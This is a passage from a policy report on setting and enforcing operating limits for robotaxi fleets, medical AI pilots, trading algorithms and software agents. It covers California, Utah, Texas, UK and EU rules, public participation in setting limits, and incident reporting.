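A cap is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector only has to count cars. It is also the bluntest, since it keeps 50 cars off the road even on days when a handful of agents would be enough. Caps on individual operators can still allow too many cars in total. If a city's tow trucks can deal with 100 stranded cars in an emergency, and three operators may each run 40, as many as 120 could be stranded.

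Cutting u keeps the whole fleet in service, but it is safe only if the help was unnecessary. Waymo cut u when it let its cars cross more dark traffic signals without asking for help. A coordinator preserves most of the service because it has to act only when the resource runs short, but it needs information about every unit and the authority to hold some back. If the coordinator fails, the entire fleet is affected.

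The inequality applies only where units draw on a resource that can run out. Pricing programs can keep prices high without depleting any resource, and coordinating them would make matters worse. Ten employers who share a screening model don't deplete a resource either. An envelope for that model could instead limit the share of employers in a market who rely on it, though someone would have to collect data on its use from every employer in that market.

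### Staged permission in California and Utah

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, partly to implement AB 1777, a 2024 state law. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before offering a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

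The company must also submit a safety case. The law firm Covington considers this significant because the federal regulator has only ever encouraged voluntary self-assessments. Covington also points out that the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

The mileage requirement is modest. A car that meets a dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles would meet only about five in each stage. Ten test cars could drive the distance in a few weeks and would never overload a staff large enough for hundreds of cars, because a staff shortage depends on how many cars are out at once, not how far they drive. A regulator could also limit the fleet size in stages, for example to 100, 300 and 1,000 cars, and require a simulated blackout before each increase.

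Utah bases the level of physician review on the number of patients instead. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

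These stages would probably catch a common error but could easily miss a rare one. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 patients are affected, and a chance below 1% that none of the first 500 are. If the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 are affected. Physicians save little time during the early stages, but these involve so few patients that the delay matters little.

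Checking prescriptions one at a time can also miss a harm that builds up across patients. If the list includes antibiotic creams, for instance, each prescription could be reasonable on its own while thousands of them contribute to antibiotic resistance. A limit on total antibiotic prescriptions would address that risk.

### Thirty-second calls and two-minute directions

Since 1 July 2026, a company with driverless cars in California has had to certify that emergency officials who call its dedicated line will reach staff within 30 seconds. The staff must know what the car is doing and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. The same time limit applies to a voice link in each car.

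Waymo need not have spent much to meet this limit during the San Francisco blackout. Dispatchers were on hold for most of their time on calls to Waymo, so the two sides talked for less than 78 minutes over about five hours. Two or three people with no other duties could probably have handled those calls. A few staff reserved for emergency calls can therefore be enough even when the general queue is very long.

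Emergency officials can also send a geofencing message, which names an area for driverless cars to leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet. According to the California DMV's announcement, the purpose is to clear emergency zones, and a company whose cars stay or enter may face restrictions or suspension. But the rule sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. After public comments, the DMV changed its draft to match the wording of AB 1777, under which the company only has to "issue direction" to its fleet within the two minutes. A car waiting at a dark junction for an agent's answer might receive the direction and still be unable to leave.

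A third measure covers traffic offences, for which there is no driver to ticket. A police officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the notice carries no set penalty, while a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. The notices can still help the DMV spot a pattern and request data about it.

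### Restrictions short of a ban

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, cars operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, were freezing at junctions and blocking emergency crews. The DMV did not want to shut down the service, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Halving a fleet reduces how often its cars encounter pedestrians without changing how each car responds. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars.

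Under the new rules, the DMV can reduce a company's daily fleet in a particular area, narrow its operational design domain, shorten its hours or require a person in each car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately. The company may request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. These powers apply to one company at a time, so the DMV would have to restrict each operator separately to cap their combined fleet size.

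On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called the cars an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes a video of another car trying to pass police officers as they held back traffic.

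Cars that drive into closed lanes have probably failed to meet their specification, so this is a more ordinary problem than the blackout, but it still provides evidence about enforcement. Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide in May after similar incidents, updated its software and resumed in late July, but the problem returned. This time the DMV will decide when the company can resume in California, and Waymo must first show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

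The restriction appears to disrupt service moderately. Waymo still provides over half a million trips a week on other streets, though some take longer. The company also stopped using freeways in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says the incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so the restriction's benefit is preventing a crash that might have happened later.

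A cap on the whole fleet could do more harm, because some riders would switch to human drivers. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers implies that its cars avoid about one crash with serious injury or death for every 5 million miles. If a cap replaced 10 million driverless miles with average human driving, the city could expect about two more such crashes. This estimate is rough because some riders would take a bus or stay at home, but a regulator should weigh it against the obstruction that the cap would prevent.

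### Penalties from 2028, and the Texas rules

*California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reports that robotaxi companies will face fines of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The law, SB 1246, applies from 1 July 2028. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), written on behalf of California's cities, explains that companies currently have no duty to send anyone to a stalled car, so local emergency staff may have to deal with it themselves.

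According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to dispatch a technician immediately when a stuck car is causing an obstruction or when an emergency official requests one. A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of the dispatch rules and up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The money goes to the city or county that sued, and the court can consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

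The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician. A dispatcher on hold has not yet made that request, so the period starts promptly only if the company also meets the 30-second limit for calls. The fine does not apply to shorter obstructions, even though a few minutes can matter to a patient. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes an August 2025 incident that would have been borderline, in which a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City and a police officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it.

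For a fleet, the most important part of SB 1246 may be the requirement that a company maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. This is close to writing n × u ≤ C into law. However, the company identifies that maximum through its own analysis, so a low estimate would weaken the communications requirement. The staffing requirement also has an exception for wider telecommunications failures, which might well accompany a large blackout.

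According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft of the law included a 20-minute response time, to be met at least 90% of the time, and would have required companies to clear an obstructing car within five minutes if it could drive and within 30 minutes if it could not. The final law has no such deadlines and requires the DMV to issue guidelines on response times by July 2028, taking into account each fleet's size and concentration.

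Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected in April that the bill imposed rigid instructions instead of performance standards. That objection is reasonable for rules such as the one specifying which contractors can supply technicians, but weaker for the deadlines, which would have set a required result and let companies decide how to achieve it.

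Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that companies would need a licence and an emergency response plan, and would face closer state oversight. The underlying law, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, relies largely on the company's own statement that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. It sets no minimum number of test miles, but the state can restrict or withdraw the licence of a company whose cars endanger the public.

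A company can therefore start sooner in Texas, and the state relies more on acting after something goes wrong. Texas also bars its cities from regulating driverless cars. San Francisco cannot regulate them either, but it will be able to sue from 2028. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would set national standards for how robotaxis behave around emergencies (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

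### Automatic halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges have more experience than road regulators with automatic limits. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Two federal regulators investigated, and their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for one large investor. It was instructed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

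High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This increased trading volume, so the program sold even faster, as instructed. Its instructions were based on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales.

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic control at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though buyers might have returned anyway.

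Regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares. In the current American system, a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The band limits a price that all the traders produce together, so the exchange can act without working out whose program is responsible.

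Other controls apply to individual firms. American brokers must screen orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed preset financial limits. In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China began halting its whole stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing it for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities abandoned the system. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, which can trigger it. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses on American exchanges made it difficult to price many investment funds.

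An automatic halt is harder for robotaxi operators because stopped cars, unlike cancelled orders, can block a street. A fleet-wide halt would need to stop new trips first and give the cars already on the road somewhere to go.

### Limits for software agents

An organisation that runs AI agents can write an operating envelope using three kinds of limit. Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools an agent can use, spending limits cap how much it can spend, and rate limits cap how often it can act. These limits are common in ordinary software, but organisations often set them separately for each agent, which may not be enough given the capacity inequality.

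Suppose a company runs 500 purchasing agents that can each spend $1,000 a day, or $500,000 in total. If the company can afford to lose only $100,000 on a bad day, it could lower each agent's limit to $200, but this would block many ordinary purchases. It could instead keep the $1,000 limits and have its payment system refuse all purchases once the day's total reaches $100,000. Most agents would then work normally on most days, though an urgent purchase late on a busy day might fail.

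A limit is more reliable when it is enforced outside the agent than when it is only written in the agent's instructions. In the server experiment by Huang and colleagues, telling the five agents to prioritize the shared limit of 20 units did not prevent an overload. A server that refused any request above 4 units would have prevented it, because 5 × 4 = 20. But this cap would also have stopped an agent from using spare capacity when the others needed little.

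Limits on each agent also fail if an agent can start copies of itself, so the organisation should set the limit on the account that pays for all of them. When agents from many organisations use the same service, such as a booking site, usually only the service can count their combined requests.

An automatic stop that cuts off an agent's access after it cancels one flight and before it books another leaves the traveller without a flight. The envelope should therefore let an agent that has reached the limit finish or reverse a step it has already begun.

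## Including affected people in setting the limits

Somebody has to choose the numbers in an operating envelope, such as the 30 seconds in which California's robotaxi companies must answer an emergency call. Suppose a city learns from tests and simulations that a robotaxi fleet would prevent ten serious crashes a year but delay 40 emergency vehicles by three minutes each. More testing could make these estimates more precise, but it could not show whether the trade-off is acceptable. That depends on how people value the two harms and on whether it is fair to put patients at risk for the benefit of other road users.

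Developers and regulators make most of these judgements now. A developer that writes its own safety case also decides what "safe" means in it, and California's DMV has to decide whether a risk is "unreasonable" without a definition of the word. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked how safe self-driving cars should be. Respondents all wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about whether to compare the cars with an average driver, a careful and competent one, or one who never causes a crash. The commissions recommended that a minister set the standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

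Affected people may also know things that the developer and the regulator don't. San Francisco's dispatchers, for example, had struggled to get help through Waymo's hotline six months before the blackout.

### From comment to veto

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people. The ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein called the middle rungs, which include consultation, tokenism, because people can speak there but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Four forms matter most for autonomous systems:

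| Form | What affected people can do | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Object to a rule that officials have drafted | The regulator | California's vehicle rules |
| Consultation | Answer questions while the rule is still taking shape | The regulator | Britain's safety principles |
| Joint design | Write part of the rule | Both together | A food charity's algorithm in Pittsburgh |
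| Veto | Refuse permission | Each holder of a veto | Local consent to robotaxi services in England |

The ladder measures power, but giving one group more power does not always produce a better decision. A neighbourhood with a veto could keep out cars that would make the rest of the city safer.

### What comments changed in California

California law gives the public a right to comment on draft regulations and obliges the agency to respond to objections in writing. The DMV's first draft of its new vehicle rules appeared in August 2024, and the final rules took effect 20 months later. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records three comment periods, one of about six weeks and two of 15 days each, and explains what the department did with the comments. Some of the results were:

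| Draft rule | Comments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each remote assistant needs a permit | Assistants do not drive the car | Dropped |
| Test reports must list every disengagement | The industry said other measures were closer to safety | Replaced by reports of system failures |
| Companies must report material changes to a safety case within ten business days | The meaning of "material" was unclear and the work burdensome | Dropped |
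| Heavy vehicles may not carry passengers | Transport agencies, accessibility advocates and shuttle makers wanted an exemption | Exemption for small shuttles run by or with public bodies or universities |
| Heavy trucks must stay off most streets with limits of 25 mph or less | Companies could not feasibly meet the conditions | Kept, with easier exceptions and no need to list every route |

The last of the five rows comes closest to a rejection. The DMV kept the restriction on trucks because of the risks near homes and schools, but let trucks take a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

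Several of the changes saved companies work, and some are easy to defend. Disengagement counts included every time a test driver took over, even as a precaution, so a cautious company could look worse than a careless one. Permits for remote assistants would have helped the DMV check individual driving records but would not have put more people on duty during a blackout. Dropping the ten-day notice is harder to justify, because the DMV will now see a revised safety case only when the company applies for something or the department asks, and the department may not know when to ask.

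People outside the industry had more influence before the drafting began. According to the California State Assembly, the legislature passed AB 1777, the 2024 law behind the rules on emergencies, in response to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials. The law created duties that the DMV could not remove, but it also gave commenters grounds to oppose stricter ones. When they objected that the DMV's draft went further than AB 1777, the department cut several requirements back to match the law.

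### The British safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, which will be used in deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use British roads. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that ministers must consult businesses in the industry and organisations that represent road users and road safety.

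The government began with a call for evidence in the summer of 2025. It received 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations, according to its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). The organisations included nine insurers, seven developers or manufacturers, and 11 safety and road user groups, but no disability groups or local representative groups.

The government also commissioned workshops with 84 members of the public (Department for Transport, *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, 2026). Drivers and non-drivers met separately in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and discussed what evidence would persuade them that a car was safe. They wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted information directly from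 manufacturers.

Most drivers thought that most people on British roads drive carefully and competently, but nobody in the Leicester group of non-drivers thought so. Participants accepted the standard only once they understood it to be higher than the average driver's. The organisers had shown them a diagram that placed it above the average, so the diagram may partly explain their support.

The draft, published in June 2026, contains ten principles. One requires cars to interact safely with emergency services, and another requires them to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The second would probably rule out a fleet that reduced total injuries but doubled those to pedestrians. The department had proposed a principle on fairness in its call for evidence, and most respondents supported it.

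The Department for Transport set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allowed a higher one. Some respondents and workshop participants had wanted a higher standard, but the department replied that nobody had defined one and that imposing one could delay the safety benefits. It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because early British fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics. The workshop researchers had recommended basing the principles on driving behaviour and adding concrete, measurable criteria. The draft follows the first recommendation but mostly lacks such criteria.

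A larger gap is that the principles focus on the individual vehicle rather than the fleet. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers. The San Francisco blackout is a good reason to doubt this, since cars that were each waiting cautiously for advice could together block streets. Separate licences for operators of driverless vehicles may deal with the problem.

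The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft principles. The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that they set no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the cars. Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reported this objection after MPs debated the subject on 25 November, when the principles were still a draft. The government plans to put a final version to Parliament in 2027.

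### How little participation Article 27 demands

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) lists these organisations as public bodies, providers of public services, and financial firms that use AI for credit decisions or some kinds of insurance. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit-scoring software, according to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*.

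The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

None of these steps requires the deployer to speak to anyone in the groups it has listed. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. EU data protection law is slightly more demanding, as it requires organisations that assess risky uses of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

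CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards of Article 27 of the EU AI Act. That scope leaves out much of the harm caused by combinations of systems. Private employers that screen applicants with AI generally have no duty under the article, so ten of them could share a model without anyone assessing its effect on applicants. The article also exempts AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, and rent-setting software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even where the duty applies, each deployer assesses only its own use.

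### A food charity's algorithm

A project in Pittsburgh directly involved affected people in the design. 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to choose which organisation receives each donation. A nearby one saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity's staff how they would choose who should receive each donation. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients or wrote their own scoring rules, and the researchers built a small model from each person's answers. For every donation, each model ranked the recipients, and the system counted the rankings as votes using the Borda count, which gives recipients more points for higher places.

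Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs and that the process was fair. The researchers found that the algorithm distributed food better than the staff's past decisions had. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity made decisions. It was a small project in which everyone wanted the charity to succeed, so it is weak evidence about how the method would work between a city and a company that disagree.

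The method could still suit one part of the robotaxi problem, the order in which staff help stranded cars. Dispatchers, bus drivers, residents and passengers could compare pairs of cases, such as a car blocking a full bus and one that has stopped with a frightened passenger inside. The British workshops, a more recent trial of public deliberation, measured how opinions changed, but participants had no vote on the principles.

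### When no limit suits everyone

Suppose a city wants to limit how long a stopped robotaxi may block an emergency vehicle. Responders would accept a delay of up to 1 minute and residents up to 3, but the operator can't guarantee less than 5 minutes, so no limit suits all three.

The operator's figure differs from the others because it describes what the operator can do, not what it would tolerate. Say it runs 500 cars and its staff can free 100 a minute. If every car stops at once, the last one waits

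500 ÷ 100 = 5 minutes

With 300 cars the longest wait would be 3 minutes, and with 100 cars it would be 1 minute. The operator could also keep all 500 cars and meet the residents' limit by paying for enough staff to free 167 cars a minute. The argument over the wait limit is therefore partly about the size of the fleet and who pays for staff.

The city could settle it in several ways:

| Way of deciding | Outcome | Weakness |
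|---|---|---|
| Every group has a veto | No service unless someone gives way | One group can block a benefit to everyone else |
| Take the average | 3 minutes | A group can shift the result by exaggerating |
| Take the middle value | 3 minutes | The result depends on which groups count |
| Borda count | 3 minutes | The result can depend on which options are on the ballot |
| A regulator decides and gives reasons | Any of the three | The regulator may rely on the operator's own data |
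| The groups negotiate | Perhaps 100 cars at first, then more as staffing grows | Groups with time and lawyers do better |

In the Borda count, each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. If the residents' second choice is 1 minute, the 3-minute limit gets four points, the 1-minute limit three and the 5-minute limit two.

Averaging is the easiest method to manipulate. If the operator claimed it could guarantee only 11 minutes, the average would rise from 3 to 5, while the middle value would stay at 3. But the middle value depends on how the city divides the groups. If the city counted the fire and ambulance services as separate groups that each wanted 1 minute, the middle value would fall to 2.

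None of the voting methods accounts for how much each group stands to lose. Responders speak partly for patients who cannot attend a meeting, which is a good reason to give their figure extra weight. But a fleet of 100 cars, the responders' limit, prevents fewer crashes than one of 500. A regulator could weigh both harms and start with 100 cars while it collects better evidence. It should publish its reasons so that the groups can challenge them.

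### Who takes part, and what it costs them

Participation takes work, and companies can pay people to do it. Britain's call for evidence had 39 questions. The consultation that followed had 36, although it stated that readers needed no technical expertise. In California, one of the 15-day comment periods ran from 3 to 18 December, which left volunteer groups little time to study revised regulations. Public bodies could ask fewer questions and pay community groups for their time, though the payments would need funding and someone would have to decide which groups receive them.

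The people who take part may also differ from the people affected. The British workshops recruited participants directly, which avoids relying on whoever responds. But the group of rural non-drivers was the smallest, with 11 people, partly because of the journey to the venue in Norwich. People without cars are among those a driverless service might affect most. Transport to the venue would have helped, and a larger random sample would give a better picture of public opinion. Even with both, a small group such as wheelchair users might have too few members present to be heard, so organisers may need to reserve places for them.

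If most of the detailed comments come from companies, a regulator can gradually adopt the companies' view, which political scientists call capture. The changes in California do not prove that this happened, since a company's objection can be correct. When a regulator publishes its reasons, outsiders can at least judge each change.

Consultation can also be a formality. UK Parliament's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026) reports that the British government made one change to the regulations after consulting on its permits for driverless passenger services. The change allowed the government to share more information with emergency responders. The draft may already have been good, or ministers may have made up their minds before consulting. It would be easier to tell if they announced beforehand which parts were still open to change.

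Delaying driverless cars leads to more crashes if they are safer than human drivers, as Waymo's crash figures suggest. But Waymo kept carrying passengers under the old rules while the DMV consulted. The long process delayed driverless heavy trucks and the department's new powers over existing fleets, so a faster one would have helped both the city and the industry. Regulators can reduce the harm to both by setting a provisional limit and revising it after the consultation.

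### Cities with effects but little authority

The obstructions robotaxis cause are mostly on city streets, but state or national governments usually decide whether robotaxis may operate. In California, cities regulate taxis, while the state authorises robotaxi services. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to offer commercial service throughout the city. According to the California State Assembly, the authority's letter described cars that had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. The state approved the service that August.

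There are good arguments for central control. Cars cross city boundaries, few cities have the engineers to assess a driving system, and a city might refuse permission mainly to protect its taxi trade. But a state government has less reason than a mayor to act on stalled robotaxis, because many of its voters never encounter one.

In England, a national agency grants permits for driverless passenger services, but under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* a service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of each local authority that licenses taxis in the area. If an authority does not respond within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. Road authorities and the emergency services have a right only to be consulted.

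The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) confirms that a valid refusal ends the application and that the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal. This gives officials, though not residents directly, a real veto. The authority need not assess whether the cars can drive safely, but it may consider matters such as where they would operate, how many there would be and what they would do between trips.

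The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) says that London can use this power only once for each permit and has no say over testing. The committee wants Transport for London, which already licenses the capital's taxis, to license driverless services too. The Department for Transport (2026) defends the present system as a consistent national approach that the Law Commissions recommended. The Urban Transport Group, which represents city transport authorities, has proposed national safety standards with local licensing, so that cities would not have to repeat the technical assessment.

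Local licensing would matter most for the size of a fleet. At present, Transport for London must approve or refuse each application as submitted. It could refuse a service with 1,000 cars, but it could not approve 300 of them. To get a fleet of 300, it would have to persuade the company to apply for that number before the six weeks began.

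## Reporting and investigating incidents in which nothing broke

Even a well-chosen limit will not prevent every harm, so someone has to notice the harm that still occurs and find out why. While a crash leaves damage and usually a police report, a robotaxi that delays an ambulance for four minutes and then drives away leaves little evidence except the company's logs and the ambulance crew's memory. Others can learn from the incident only if a rule requires the company to report it, the data survive, and an investigator publishes the cause.

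### Three triggers for a report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current order took effect in June 2025 and names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Companies must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

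Under the order, an allegation in a news story or lawsuit starts the five-day reporting period, even if the company has not checked it. But a crash must involve a physical impact, so blocking an ambulance counts only if it contributes to a collision, such as when the ambulance swerves around the car and hits a cyclist.

California's rules of April 2026 come closer by requiring companies to report each "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. According to the California State Assembly, the report must state how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the manufacturer's cars were stuck at once. Previously, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

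Under this definition, Waymo would still have had to report only about 60 of its 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco blackout, because in the rest the car drove on by itself. If a car blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and moved once an agent answered, the company would not have to report it. If two companies each had one car stuck in the same street, each could truthfully report that none of its other cars was involved.

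Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. The developer of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident. The page *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as an "incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident need not be a malfunction, so developers may have to report harm from a system that works as specified.

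According to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the developer must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of infrastructure. Requiring a likely causal link works poorly when several systems produce the harm together, since each developer could reasonably conclude that someone else's system was the cause. The American order requires only an allegation, but it covers a narrow kind of harm.

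Article 72 requires developers to monitor their high-risk systems after release and, "where relevant", to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This analysis directly addresses systemic harm, but a developer sees mainly its own system's side of an interaction.

Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 27 was delayed as part of a wider postponement of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The two articles will probably have little effect before those dates, because they apply only to high-risk systems. The delay does at least leave time to settle the wording. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) criticises many terms in the definition of a serious incident as vague or undefined.

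None of the three sets of rules reliably captures the harms in the earlier cases:

| Reporting rule | Blocked ambulance | Raised rent | Applicant wrongly rejected by ten employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Only if it contributes to a collision | No | No |
| California's immobilization reports | Only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car | No | No |
| EU Article 73 | Generally no, because separate EU law covers vehicles | No, because rent-setting software is not on the high-risk list | Only if the rejections breach a duty such as non-discrimination |

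### How the school bus incidents came to light

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Nobody had been hit, so the crash order did not apply. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only one source, a media report about one car in Atlanta.

Waymo found a cause by looking at many events together. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.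 No part had failed, and a single event might have looked like an isolated misjudgement.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its inquiry happened after the update. NHTSA therefore opened a second inquiry in November 2026 to assess the fix. The agency has not published the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how large the remaining problem is.

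Even the total would be hard to interpret without the distance driven or the number of buses encountered. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations around its buses in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. California now requires companies to report their total mileage. NHTSA declined to add mileage to its order. It said that the reports are an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation.

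NHTSA also refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It estimates that a crash report takes two hours and that all companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on them. At two hours each, reporting Waymo's 1,593 blackout stoppages would have taken 3,186 hours, a sixth of that national total, for one evening in one city. That is a good reason not to use the full form for minor events, but a company could export the time, place and length of every stop from its logs with much less work. Waymo counted its blackout stoppages within about six weeks.

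Complaints from third parties can reveal problems that companies don't have to report. In a letter to developers in July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and called the cars' inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a functional insufficiency. The letter doesn't give the number of incidents, but the crash order alone is unlikely to have revealed the pattern. NHTSA says it also relies on consumer complaints and news reports. Dispatchers and bus drivers are particularly useful sources because they see every operator's cars.

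Tenants and job applicants find it harder to recognise a pattern. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know which model scored the application or whether other employers use it. A regulator could find repeated rejections by pooling employers' records, but would need to know which records concern the same person. Employers could use the pooled records as a blacklist if they got hold of them. Replacing names with codes and giving only the regulator access would reduce that risk, though a detailed CV can identify someone without a name.

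### What seven companies told Senator Markey

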